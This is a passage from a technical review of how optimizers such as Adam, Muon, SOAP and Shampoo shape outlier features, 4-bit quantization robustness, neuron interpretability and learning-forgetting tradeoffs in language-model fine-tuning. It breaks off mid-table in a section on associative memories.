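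For example, the sign step for the gradient (1, 0) is (1, 0). Rotating the gradient by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5), whose sign step is (1, 1). The step has turned by 45 degrees instead of 30, and it has become longer.

Momentum preserves the rotational symmetry of SGD and Muon, because summing rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their sum. Muon's Newton–Schulz rounds also preserve it, since they use only matrix products. When the gradients are rotated by R, Shampoo's row statistic L becomes RLRᵀ, so its step rotates with them. SOAP's step does too, because it runs Adam in axes that rotate with the gradients.

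Random starting weights normally have no preferred direction. If every update also rotates with the weights, training is as likely to produce a rotated network as the original, so large features are no more likely to lie along the axes than in any other direction. This guarantee doesn't hold for Adam, because its updates depend on the coordinates, but that alone doesn't imply that outliers must appear or determine how large they would become. Milligan (2026) shows in a thesis on Adam that the choice of basis can also improve or destroy the optimizer's performance.

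### Ruling out other causes

Elhage and colleagues first tested layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. The standard version depends slightly on the axes, because it subtracts the average over coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They replaced it with a version that uses one scale for all coordinates and doesn't subtract the average. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were at least as strong.

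Next they considered rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which also depend on the coordinates. Randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than the variation between training runs, so the finished model's performance didn't depend on its original axes. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used a single rotation for all layers, and the other used a separate one for each read from and write to the stream.

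Both models trained as well as the original, and kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the layers' own coordinates, in which the weights are stored and Adam computes its averages. With independent rotations, only slight outliers remained in those coordinates, which suggests that layers build up outliers together when they share axes.

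Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the most likely remaining cause of the outliers but didn't train a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in a LessWrong post by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD took about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so slower progress can't explain the missing outliers.

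### Step size, epsilon and rotated axes

He et al. asked which part of Adam matters for outlier features in larger models, mostly using transformers with about 130 million parameters. Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced kurtosis without slowing convergence. So did raising Adam's ε, which makes its steps less like sign steps. At 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cut the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

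Their strongest evidence comes from changing only the axes. SOAP, which is AdamW in rotated coordinates, produced far smaller outliers than AdamW. The same happened when they ran AdaFactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory, in Shampoo's coordinates. Dividing by a running estimate of the gradient's size therefore doesn't cause large outliers if the division uses different axes from the residual stream.

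To measure the practical effect, they trained versions of the 125-million-parameter model OPT and rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits. The default model's perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4. SOAP combined with a new transformer block took it only from 14.71 to 14.87. But that comparison also removes dropout (a method that randomly switches off units during training) and raises the learning rate, and the 63.4 has a standard deviation of 50. Holding the learning rate, dropout and ε fixed gives a cleaner picture:

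| Block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Rise in perplexity at 8 bits, AdamW | Rise in perplexity at 8 bits, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with normalization | 61.4 | 5.1 | 43.6 | 1.63 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| Outlier Protected, no standard normalization | 12.0 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

SOAP reduces kurtosis and the damage from rounding in every block, and either remedy alone prevents the collapse. The standard block trained with SOAP still has a kurtosis of 5.1. Kurtosis should lie between 1 and 3 without a privileged basis, so some alignment with the axes remains, perhaps because each coordinate still has its own normalization scale parameter.

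Kurtosis doesn't fully predict how much rounding damages a model. In the standard block, a larger ε lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but perplexity after rounding rose from 59 to 216.

### What normalization contributes

The third row of the table seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues, who had ruled out layer normalization as a cause of outliers. But they replaced one form of it with another, while He and colleagues removed it. Their Outlier Protected block limits the attention scores by normalizing queries and keys, and scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream. At 1.2 billion parameters it reached the same perplexity as the standard block, 13.9, but its kurtosis peaked around 20, while the standard block's exceeded 1,000. The form of normalization with no learned scales had the highest kurtosis of those He and colleagues compared. Outliers can therefore form without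 learned scales, but normalization itself makes them much larger.

An identity helps to separate the two causes. Let X hold the activations for n inputs and d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The matrix XXᵀ compares inputs with one another, XᵀX compares coordinates, and the squared entries of both matrices have the same sum. He and colleagues split the second sum into its diagonal and the rest:

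n²d · kurtosis + Σ(products between different coordinates)² = Σ(products between inputs)²

If a deep layer represents all inputs almost identically, the right-hand side is large, up to n²d² compared with nd² for unrelated inputs. Kurtosis or the products between coordinates, on the left, must then be large too. If the component that all inputs share lies along one axis, kurtosis is d. If it spreads evenly over all axes, kurtosis is 1 and the products between coordinates account for the rest of the left-hand side.

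In the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the layer with the worst outliers was also the one where inputs looked most alike, with an average similarity above 0.8. He et al. report that this link between outliers and input similarity depends on whether the optimizer works coordinate by coordinate. This suggests that the architecture largely determines how strong the shared component becomes, and the optimizer largely determines whether it collects in a few coordinates. The identity is exact, but nobody has derived from it how large outliers will become during training.

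### Attention to the first token

Attention may also contribute to outlier features. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) noticed in *From Attention to Activation* that attention heads in GPT-2 and Llama models mostly attend to the first token, which usually carries little information. The softmax function forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still attend to something. The first token is the only one that every token in the sequence can attend to.

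Adding 1 to the softmax's denominator lets an attention head attend to nothing. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, this change cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% and left performance unchanged. Outliers persisted in the residual stream, so attention to the first token can't be their main cause. That attention may still contribute to the most extreme outliers, which occur at the first token's position.

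Kaul and colleagues then varied the optimizer. Per-token kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which divides by √v but has no momentum) and about 3 with SGD. Dividing each coordinate by its own √v is thus enough to create outliers, and momentum makes them worse. The SGD model had the highest perplexity, so this comparison isolates the optimizer's effect less well than the one by Caples and Neuhaus.

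Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradient by an orthogonal matrix Q, runs Adam on the result and rotates the step back:

W ← W − η Qᵀ · Adam(QG)

Together with the modified softmax, OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Rounding the weights to 4 bits then raised perplexity only from 16.3 to 17.1 in a 350-million-parameter model, and from 13.3 to 13.6 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. SOAP, which also works in rotated axes, had already removed most outliers while converging faster per step than AdamW. OrthoAdam still divides entry by entry, so its results also support the explanation that outliers depend on the axes in which the optimizer divides.

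### Muon at a trillion tokens

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, tested the idea over a much longer run, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. They combined Muon with single-scale normalization and added a learned matrix after the embedding table to spread out large values that start there. The matrix addresses a gap in the rotation argument, because people who use Muon usually still train the embeddings with Adam.

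Park and colleagues trained a model with an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in a standard model. They report that it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks with 4-bit rounding, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam, and that their method lengthened training by only 2%. The near-zero kurtosis is good evidence that language models don't need outliers, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from Muon, because the method changed three things at once.

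Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argue that Adam's running average of squared gradients helps make a model's token vectors point in similar directions. Modifying this average gave them better embeddings and, when the dataset was large enough, better language models. A model trained with Muon on its inner matrices could still have this problem if its embeddings are trained with Adam.

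### Outliers that don't depend on Adam

The rotation argument applies only to the residual stream. Inside a layer, nonlinear operations such as softmax depend on the individual coordinates of their input, so those coordinates are meaningful under any optimizer. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced large values that appeared during training with 4-bit arithmetic to such operations.

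Softmax gives a token almost no weight only if its score is far below the others, so learning to ignore irrelevant tokens pushes scores apart. The largest score grew from 4 to 10 during training. The feed-forward layers of many recent models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input. The two weight matrices increasingly aligned during training, and when they align, doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. Linear attention, which has no softmax, produced milder outliers overall but had large values in its gates.

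Dong and colleagues found that large values moved between coordinates early in training and later settled in a few fixed ones. They therefore corrected rounding errors only in those coordinates, and kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, the extra loss from 4-bit training fell from 0.94% to 0.58%. They compared architectures, so their results don't show how much the optimizer contributed to the large values settling in fixed coordinates.

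Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, link outliers to the weights' largest singular values. For the largest activation in one layer of the image model SigLIP2, the top three singular directions accounted for 99% of the total magnitude, compared with 19% in the same layer of CLIP, an older model with less training. To reduce outliers, they fine-tune with a form of weight decay that shrinks large singular values much more than small ones. This improved ImageNet accuracy by up to 7% when both weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits.

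Large singular values explain how an activation vector can become large, but not why a single coordinate stands out. A matrix W and its rotated version RW have the same singular values, even when only one of them writes to a single axis. The layers in question are feed-forward layers, where the nonlinearity can single out the coordinate axes. The singular-value result therefore complements the rotation argument instead of replacing it.

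When Chavan and colleagues switched a model pretrained with AdamW to Muon, the outliers hardly shrank. A commenter on Caples and Neuhaus's post had predicted that they would also persist after a switch to SGD. Such an optimizer treats all directions alike, so it tends neither to create alignment with the axes nor to undo it.

### Fewer outliers don't guarantee better quantization

Muon limits outliers the most, but its models don't survive rounding best, so outliers are not the whole problem. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers to the same loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, models of the same size performed about equally well. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks after rounding, for four of the six optimizers.

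| Optimizer | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.15% | 49.23% | 59.22% | 62.51% |
| Muon | 45.23% | 47.42% | 50.00% | 47.75% |
| Shampoo | 45.68% | 53.93% | 59.26% | 63.88% |
| SOAP | 46.35% | 49.08% | 46.22% | – |

Muon had the smallest outliers, measured as the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median, but its larger models lost a great deal of accuracy after rounding. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model was then barely better than its 350-million-parameter one. Shampoo had the largest outliers and lost the least accuracy.

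Vlassis and colleagues explain this by how errors travel through the network. Let Δh be the rounding error in a layer's output h. They write it as a + b, where a is the error that arrives from earlier layers and b is the error that the layer adds:

‖Δh‖²/‖h‖² = ‖a‖²/‖h‖² + ‖b‖²/‖h‖² + 2⟨a, b⟩/‖h‖²

Outliers mainly affect the error a layer adds. A network with few outliers can still do badly if its layers amplify the errors they receive. The total error predicted accuracy much better than the ratio or kurtosis did.

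These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found SOAP the most robust choice, and of Park and colleagues, who used Muon successfully at 4 bits. Part of the conflict may arise because Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers at the end of the network, while He and colleagues averaged over layers and observed that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the last layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter models were also trained on only 30 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for Park's model, so Adam's outliers may not have grown large enough to matter more than other errors.

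Later results are mixed. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models optimized with Muon lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization than those optimized with Adam on six of eight benchmarks, and had lower activation kurtosis on four. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for Muon when training with very few bits. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes a model whose 4-bit performance collapsed late in training while the kurtosis of its weights was falling. This rules out weight outliers as the cause, but the studies of Adam mostly concern activation outliers.

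The evidence that Adam aligns large features with the residual stream's axes is much stronger than the evidence that some other optimizer makes models easier to quantize.

### Neurons have axes of their own

For interpretability, it matters whether "coordinate" means an axis of the residual stream or a neuron, which is a unit in the middle of a feed-forward layer, after the nonlinearity. Suppose two units receive (1, −1) and apply max(0, z), which gives (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first turns it into (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes the function. The neuron basis is part of the architecture, whether the network is trained with SGD, Adam or Muon.

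An axis of the residual stream is special only if something like Adam makes it so, and even then it may not correspond to a meaningful feature. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates are an artefact, because the same ones are large whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with these coordinates, but leave the proper test to future work.

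Even a meaningless outlier can distort measurements. Suppose two tokens share the coordinate of 20 from the earlier example, and their other 767 coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two activation vectors are, is about 400/1,167 = 0.34, although the tokens have nothing else in common. Researchers who don't first subtract the average activation could mistake a difference in outliers between an Adam model and a Muon model for a difference in features.

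### Sparser activations with AdamW

An activation vector is sparse if only a few of its entries are far from zero. Sparse activations are easier to interpret, because fewer units need an explanation for any given input. Liu and colleagues compared sparsity in GPT-2 models after 4,000 steps of training, using

‖x‖₁ / (√d · ‖x‖₂)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖x‖₂ the ℓ2 norm. The measure is 1 if all entries are equally large and 1/√d if only one is non-zero, so lower means sparser. Activations were much sparser with AdamW than with Muon, especially the inputs to the linear layers.

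Their explanation starts from the norms behind each optimizer. For a matrix W, define ‖W‖_{α,β} as the largest possible ratio of the output's β-norm to the input's α-norm. For y = Wx, it follows that

‖y‖_β ≤ ‖W‖_{α,β} · ‖x‖_α

Muon limits how much a step can change a layer's output, measuring both input and output in the 2-norm (α = β = 2). Sign descent uses the 1-norm for the input and the largest absolute entry for the output (α = 1, β = ∞), because a matrix with entries between −1 and 1 can't produce an output entry larger than the sum of the input's absolute values. Liu and colleagues argue that limiting a weight matrix in this way also regularizes the activations in the matching norms. Adam, which approximates sign descent, would then regularize the 1-norm of the inputs, and penalties on the 1-norm are known to produce sparse solutions.

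The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because it limits the output for a given input but doesn't penalize the input. It could even support the opposite conclusion. If the weights are small and the output must be large, an input with a large 1-norm helps, and among inputs of equal Euclidean length, dense ones have the largest 1-norm. The prediction that Adam keeps the largest output entry small is also hard to reconcile with the outliers seen under Adam.

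The experiments are stronger evidence for the explanation than the derivation is. Liu and colleagues built two more optimizers from the same framework, one with α = β = 1 and one with α = β = ∞. Across all five optimizers, inputs were sparser when α was 1 and outputs were sparser when β was 1.

But their measure can't distinguish sparse features from outliers. If 70 of 768 entries are equally large and the rest are zero, the measure is 0.30. It is also 0.30 if 767 entries have size 1 and a single outlier has size 100, even though no entry is zero. Part of AdamW's apparent sparsity could therefore be due to the outliers. Removing the few largest coordinates before computing the measure, or counting how many neurons a model needs for each token, would show how much.

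### Readable neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit to study, because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) instead used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features don't have to align with individual neurons, which is part of their appeal.

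Several 2026 studies took a more favourable view of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated in October that about 90% of the "neuron poles" (each the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

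In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such claims by intervening in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

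In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a password-cracking program and the author of a gospel, which look unrelated from the input side, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

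*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

None of this work directly compares optimizers, and the models it covers allow only a rough check. Meta pretrained the Llama 3 family with AdamW, but it is less clear which optimizer Alibaba used for the Qwen models. Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot reportedly trained with a version of Muon. If both reports are right, readable neurons don't require Adam, which is what we would expect if their basis comes from the nonlinearity. But Kimi K3 and Llama differ in nearly everything else, so we can't estimate from them how much the optimizer matters.

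### What nobody has compared

Few studies directly compare the features learned under different optimizers, and most of those comparisons are crude. Ruan and colleagues and Dragutinović and colleagues have come closest with linear probes, as has Wang with frequency patterns for modular addition. No published study appears to have trained sparse autoencoders on language models that differ only in their optimizer, or traced the same circuit across such models.

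With the neuron tests of 2026, such a comparison would take fairly little compute. One could train the same model to equal loss with AdamW, SOAP and Muon, then count how many neurons each version needs per token to stay within the 2.9% limit. If AdamW's activations are sparser because its features are spread over fewer neurons, the AdamW model should need fewer neurons, and short descriptions should predict their behaviour better. If the difference in sparsity comes from outliers, the counts should be similar. SOAP would be a useful third case because it keeps Adam's entry-by-entry division but applies it along different axes.

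Sparse autoencoders trained on an Adam model and a Muon model could learn different dictionaries even if the two networks had learned the same features, unless researchers rescaled the activations first. Autoencoders can in principle represent features in any direction, so rotating the residual stream shouldn't affect them. But they learn by minimizing squared error, and a varying coordinate of size 20 contributes 400 to the squared size of the activation, compared with 767 for all the ordinary coordinates together in the earlier example. Much of an autoencoder's training would therefore go toward fitting that coordinate in an Adam model, while a Muon model would have no such coordinate to fit.

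## What happens when the model is fine-tuned

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before releasing it. After pretraining, the long first stage on general text, they train it further on a much smaller dataset, such as worked mathematics problems or pairs of instructions and answers. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the pretraining optimizer shaped, so the choice of that optimizer could affect how well the model learns the new task and how much of its earlier knowledge it retains.

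### The learning-forgetting tradeoff

Fine-tuning on mathematics usually lowers the loss on mathematics and raises the loss on general text. Researchers call the first effect learning and the second forgetting. A single run gives one pair of losses, which depends heavily on the learning rate. At a low rate the model hardly changes, so it learns and forgets little, while a high rate increases both.

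A fair comparison of two pretrained models requires fine-tuning each at many learning rates and plotting task loss against general-text loss. Each model's frontier consists of the runs that none of its other runs beats on both losses. If a model's three runs end with task and general-text losses of (2.0, 3.3), (2.2, 3.1) and (2.3, 3.2), the third run is off the frontier because the second has lower values for both. A model has the better learning-forgetting tradeoff if its frontier lies at lower losses.

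Looking at one learning rate can give the wrong answer, as the history of LoRA shows. LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding BA, the product of two smaller matrices. The rank of BA is at most r, the number of columns in B, which is often as low as 8. Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Liu and colleagues reproduced this result when they gave each method the learning rate at which it learned most. They also varied the rate and, for every LoRA run on GPT-2, found a full fine-tuning run with the same optimizer that forgot less and learned at least as much.

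### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

Liu and colleagues pretrained two GPT-2 models, one with AdamW and one with Muon, then fine-tuned both on instructions (the Alpaca dataset), mathematics (MetaMathQA) and code (Magicoder). In all six combinations of model and task, fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the best tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting earlier knowledge. They call this optimizer-model consistency. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

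They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics. AdamW again gave a better tradeoff than Muon or LoRA. They could test only half of the claim at that size, because they had no suitable Muon-pretrained model to compare.

There is some evidence that models pretrained with Muon also fine-tune better with Muon. *ProLand* (2026) reports that checkpoints of Moonlight, a language model Moonshot pretrained with Muon, did better on four benchmarks when fine-tuned with Muon than with AdamW. These checkpoints had been pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens. In *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026), Muon-style versions of LoRA were also strongest on Moonlight, compared with three models pretrained with AdamW, though results varied by model and test.

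### Why matching might reduce forgetting

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by the curvature of the pretraining loss. At the end of pretraining the gradient is close to zero, so a small change Δθ in the weights raises the loss by about

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They then estimate H for a single layer. One token's gradient for the layer is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient at its output. They approximate H by averaging products of such gradients and drop the part that depends on δ. What remains is

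forgetting ≈ ½ · average of ‖ΔW x‖² over the pretraining data

A weight change therefore causes forgetting to the extent that it shifts the layer's outputs on old inputs. The matrix norms from the discussion of sparse activations limit this shift:

‖ΔW x‖_β ≤ ‖ΔW‖_{α,β} · ‖x‖_α

The right-hand side is small if both factors are small. Liu and colleagues assume that the pretraining optimizer keeps the inputs x small in its own norm (the 1-norm for Adam, the 2-norm for Muon). They also treat the fine-tuning loss as linear, because the weights move only slightly. Each optimizer then achieves any required drop in that loss with the update that is smallest in its own norm. Using the same optimizer in both stages therefore makes both factors small in the same norm.

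For example, in a layer with 768 inputs, a sign step that changes every weight by 0.001 can shift each output by at most 0.001 · ‖x‖₁. If all the inputs have size 1, this limit is 0.77. If eight inputs have size 9.8 and the rest are zero, x has the same Euclidean length, but the limit falls to 0.08. The limit for a Muon step is the same in both cases because it depends only on the length of x. Sparse inputs, which AdamW seems to produce, therefore protect a model from sign-like steps in particular.

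The theorem holds up to constant factors and needs strong assumptions, especially the one about activations. It can explain why Muon is a poor choice for an AdamW model, but not why AdamW would be a poor choice for a Muon model, because it compares the matching optimizer only with rules whose output norm β lies between 1 and 2. Muon is in that range (β = 2), but Adam, treated as sign descent, is not (β = ∞).

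### Stronger updates, larger mismatch

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, studied how much switching optimizers after pretraining hurts performance. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table gives the best perplexity over a range of learning rates, averaged over three runs.

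| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 14.38 | 15.13 |
| Full, Adam | 14.84 | 14.95 |
| LoRA, Muon | 14.44 | 15.23 |
| LoRA, Adam | 14.72 | 15.18 |

Both models did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain them. Switching optimizers also lowered the best learning rate. Adam's fell from 0.03 on the Adam-pretrained model to 0.009 on the Muon-pretrained one, and Muon's fell from 0.9 on the Muon-pretrained model to 0.5 on the Adam-pretrained one. Qu and colleagues infer that a mismatched optimizer disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. If so, restricting the updates should help, which is why they tried LoRA.

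Relative to the models' starting perplexity, LoRA narrowed the gap between the optimizers by 39% in the Muon-pretrained model and 78% in the Adam-pretrained one. The 78% reduction is less impressive because LoRA worsened the results of both optimizers on that model, and the gap shrank only because Adam's worsened more. On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA improved the mismatched result from 14.84 to 14.72.

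The most convincing case is Llama-2-7B on mathematics. Full fine-tuning reached 61.7% accuracy with Adam and 57.4% with Muon, while LoRA reached 59.6% with both. Restricting the updates therefore helped Muon and hurt Adam. When Qu and colleagues raised LoRA's rank from 2 to 512, Muon matched or beat Adam at low and moderate ranks. At high ranks Muon got worse while Adam kept improving, as one would expect if the restriction had helped Muon.

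Fine-tuning with Muon also caused more forgetting on this task. The model's average score on five tests of commonsense reasoning was 63.5% before the mathematics training. It fell to 56.8% after full fine-tuning with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon. The model learned less mathematics with Muon, so extra learning doesn't explain the extra forgetting. With LoRA, the scores were 57.7% for Adam and 56.9% for Muon.

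The mismatch varies in severity. In the same study, Muon and Adam did about equally well on commonsense training, even with full fine-tuning. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) also note in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* that Muon is often competitive with AdamW on AdamW-pretrained models. Qu and colleagues do not settle what determines the severity.

Their theory doesn't settle this either. It considers a matrix that already handles one old example with input x and must learn a new one with input z. Sign descent and Muon make different corrections, and the ratio of the damage they do to the old example depends only on x and z, not on which optimizer originally trained the matrix. So in this model, matching the optimizers can't be what reduces forgetting.

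### More pretraining data favours AdamW

These studies mostly compare optimizers for fine-tuning a given model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) asked which pretrained model is the better starting point. They trained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters on 150 million to 154 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and StackMathQA), Alpaca's instructions and a music dataset, using 20 million tokens from each dataset. The study included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

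Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and data budget. After fine-tuning, Muon's models also had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting when pretraining data was limited, but with enough of it, AdamW's models learned more and forgot less. The table shows the smallest number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW's tradeoff was better.

| Parameters | Alpaca | GSM8K | Music | StackMathQA |
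|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

On StackMathQA, the crossover falls from 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to 10 in the largest. A common estimate of the most compute-efficient ratio is 20. Li and colleagues suggest that the crossover falls because, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrinks as models grow and its extra forgetting increases.

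All the crossovers lie between roughly 2 billion and 19 billion total tokens when each ratio is multiplied by the model's size. They show no consistent trend, although the largest model is 20 times the size of the smallest. The estimates are coarse because the budgets double from one step to the next, and 5 tokens per parameter was the lowest ratio tested. If the crossover depends on total tokens, production models trained on trillions of tokens, such as Kimi K2, are far past it, but that would be an enormous extrapolation from models of at most 600 million parameters.

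The reversal held up in several checks. Picking each model by its pretraining loss might favour AdamW, since the model with the lowest loss isn't always the best one to fine-tune. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models pretrained at higher learning rates and pooled the results, and AdamW still did better at large budgets.

Two standard remedies reduced forgetting in the 60-million-parameter models. Replay mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, and elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that matter for the pretraining loss. Both could also delay the crossover, from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter on Alpaca and StackMathQA. AdamW was still better at large budgets, except at the largest budget on StackMathQA with elastic weight consolidation.

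The choice of fine-tuning optimizer can't explain the reversal, because at large budgets on GSM8K, the AdamW-pretrained model was better than the Muon-pretrained one whether the latter was fine-tuned with AdamW or Muon. For AdamW-pretrained models, fine-tuning with AdamW was better than fine-tuning with Muon at every budget. For Muon-pretrained models, the two optimizers gave nearly the same frontier, and neither was consistently better. These results support matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining optimizer (optimizer-model consistency) for AdamW-pretrained models but not for Muon-pretrained ones.

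### Muon's weights tolerate less noise

Fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction that depends on the task, so Li and colleagues tested whether Muon's models are fragile in general by adding random noise to the weights, scaled to a fixed fraction of each matrix's size. In all 36 combinations of model size and data budget they tested, noise raised the loss more for Muon's model than for AdamW's, across a wide range of noise levels. It typically took about 1.4 times as much noise to raise the loss of AdamW's models by the same amount.

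This suggests a simple explanation for the reversal. Muon's models start from a lower loss than AdamW's, but a disturbance damages them more at every budget. They still end up ahead as long as their initial lead is large. With more data, that lead shrinks and the extra damage grows, until AdamW's models end up ahead.

The fragility might come from the flatter spectrum of Muon's weights. Random noise spreads over all directions. If the noise's total size is a fixed fraction of the weight matrix's, its size relative to the matrix's strongest direction grows with the square root of the stable rank. With the stable ranks that Liu and colleagues measured in GPT-2, this relative size would be 1.3 times as large for Muon. That is close to the observed factor of 1.4, but the two figures come from different models, and nobody has tested the connection.

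Sharpness-aware minimization is another change to pretraining that made models forget less. It computes the gradient at slightly perturbed weights, which steers training towards regions where small weight changes barely increase the loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models pretrained this way forgot less than models pretrained with AdamW at the same fine-tuning performance, even though their pretraining loss was similar or worse. This suggests that pretraining loss alone is a poor guide to how well a model will handle fine-tuning.

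### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which concerns the scores that the model gives to possible answers. For one prediction, let h be the average gap between the correct answer's score and the wrong ones, and let κ be the standard deviation of the wrong scores. The margin-to-spread ratio is

ρ = h/κ

Suppose the correct answer scores 6 and the wrong ones score 1, 2 and 3. The average gap is 4, and the ratio of that gap to the standard deviation of the wrong scores is 4.9. If the wrong scores are −1, 2 and 5, the average gap is still 4, but the ratio is only 1.6, and a small disturbance could push the highest wrong score above the correct one. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the ratio, which makes it more informative than the plain margins that Ruan and colleagues measured.

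A higher ratio gives a better guarantee against noise. If noise of standard deviation σ disturbs every score, the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the correct one is at least

ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²)

The guarantee is weak for a language model. With ρ = 5 and almost no noise, it ensures that 96% of wrong answers still score below the correct one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the other 4% would be about 1,900 tokens, and only one of them has to score above the correct answer to change the prediction.

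In the trained language models, Muon had the higher ratio at small data budgets and AdamW at large ones, which parallels the fine-tuning results. Among models trained with the same optimizer, those with a higher ratio tolerated more noise, with rank correlations of about 0.9. This relationship does not hold between optimizers at small budgets, where noise damages Muon's models more than AdamW's even though Muon's ratio is higher.

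### One step in an associative memory

To explain why the ratio shifts with the amount of data, Li and colleagues return to the linear associative memory. They store N equally common facts in a d×d matrix, with random question and answer vectors, and call γ = N/d the data budget. They compare one step of gradient descent from zero with one step of exact Muon. Let the gradient have singular values σᵢ. Because the size of the step doesn't affect the ratio, one can take the weights to be the gradient itself (with its sign reversed) for gradient descent, and its orthogonalized version for Muon. Averaged over facts, this gives:

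| | Average gap h | Spread κ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Σσᵢ²/(N − 1) | about √(d³(γ + 2)) |
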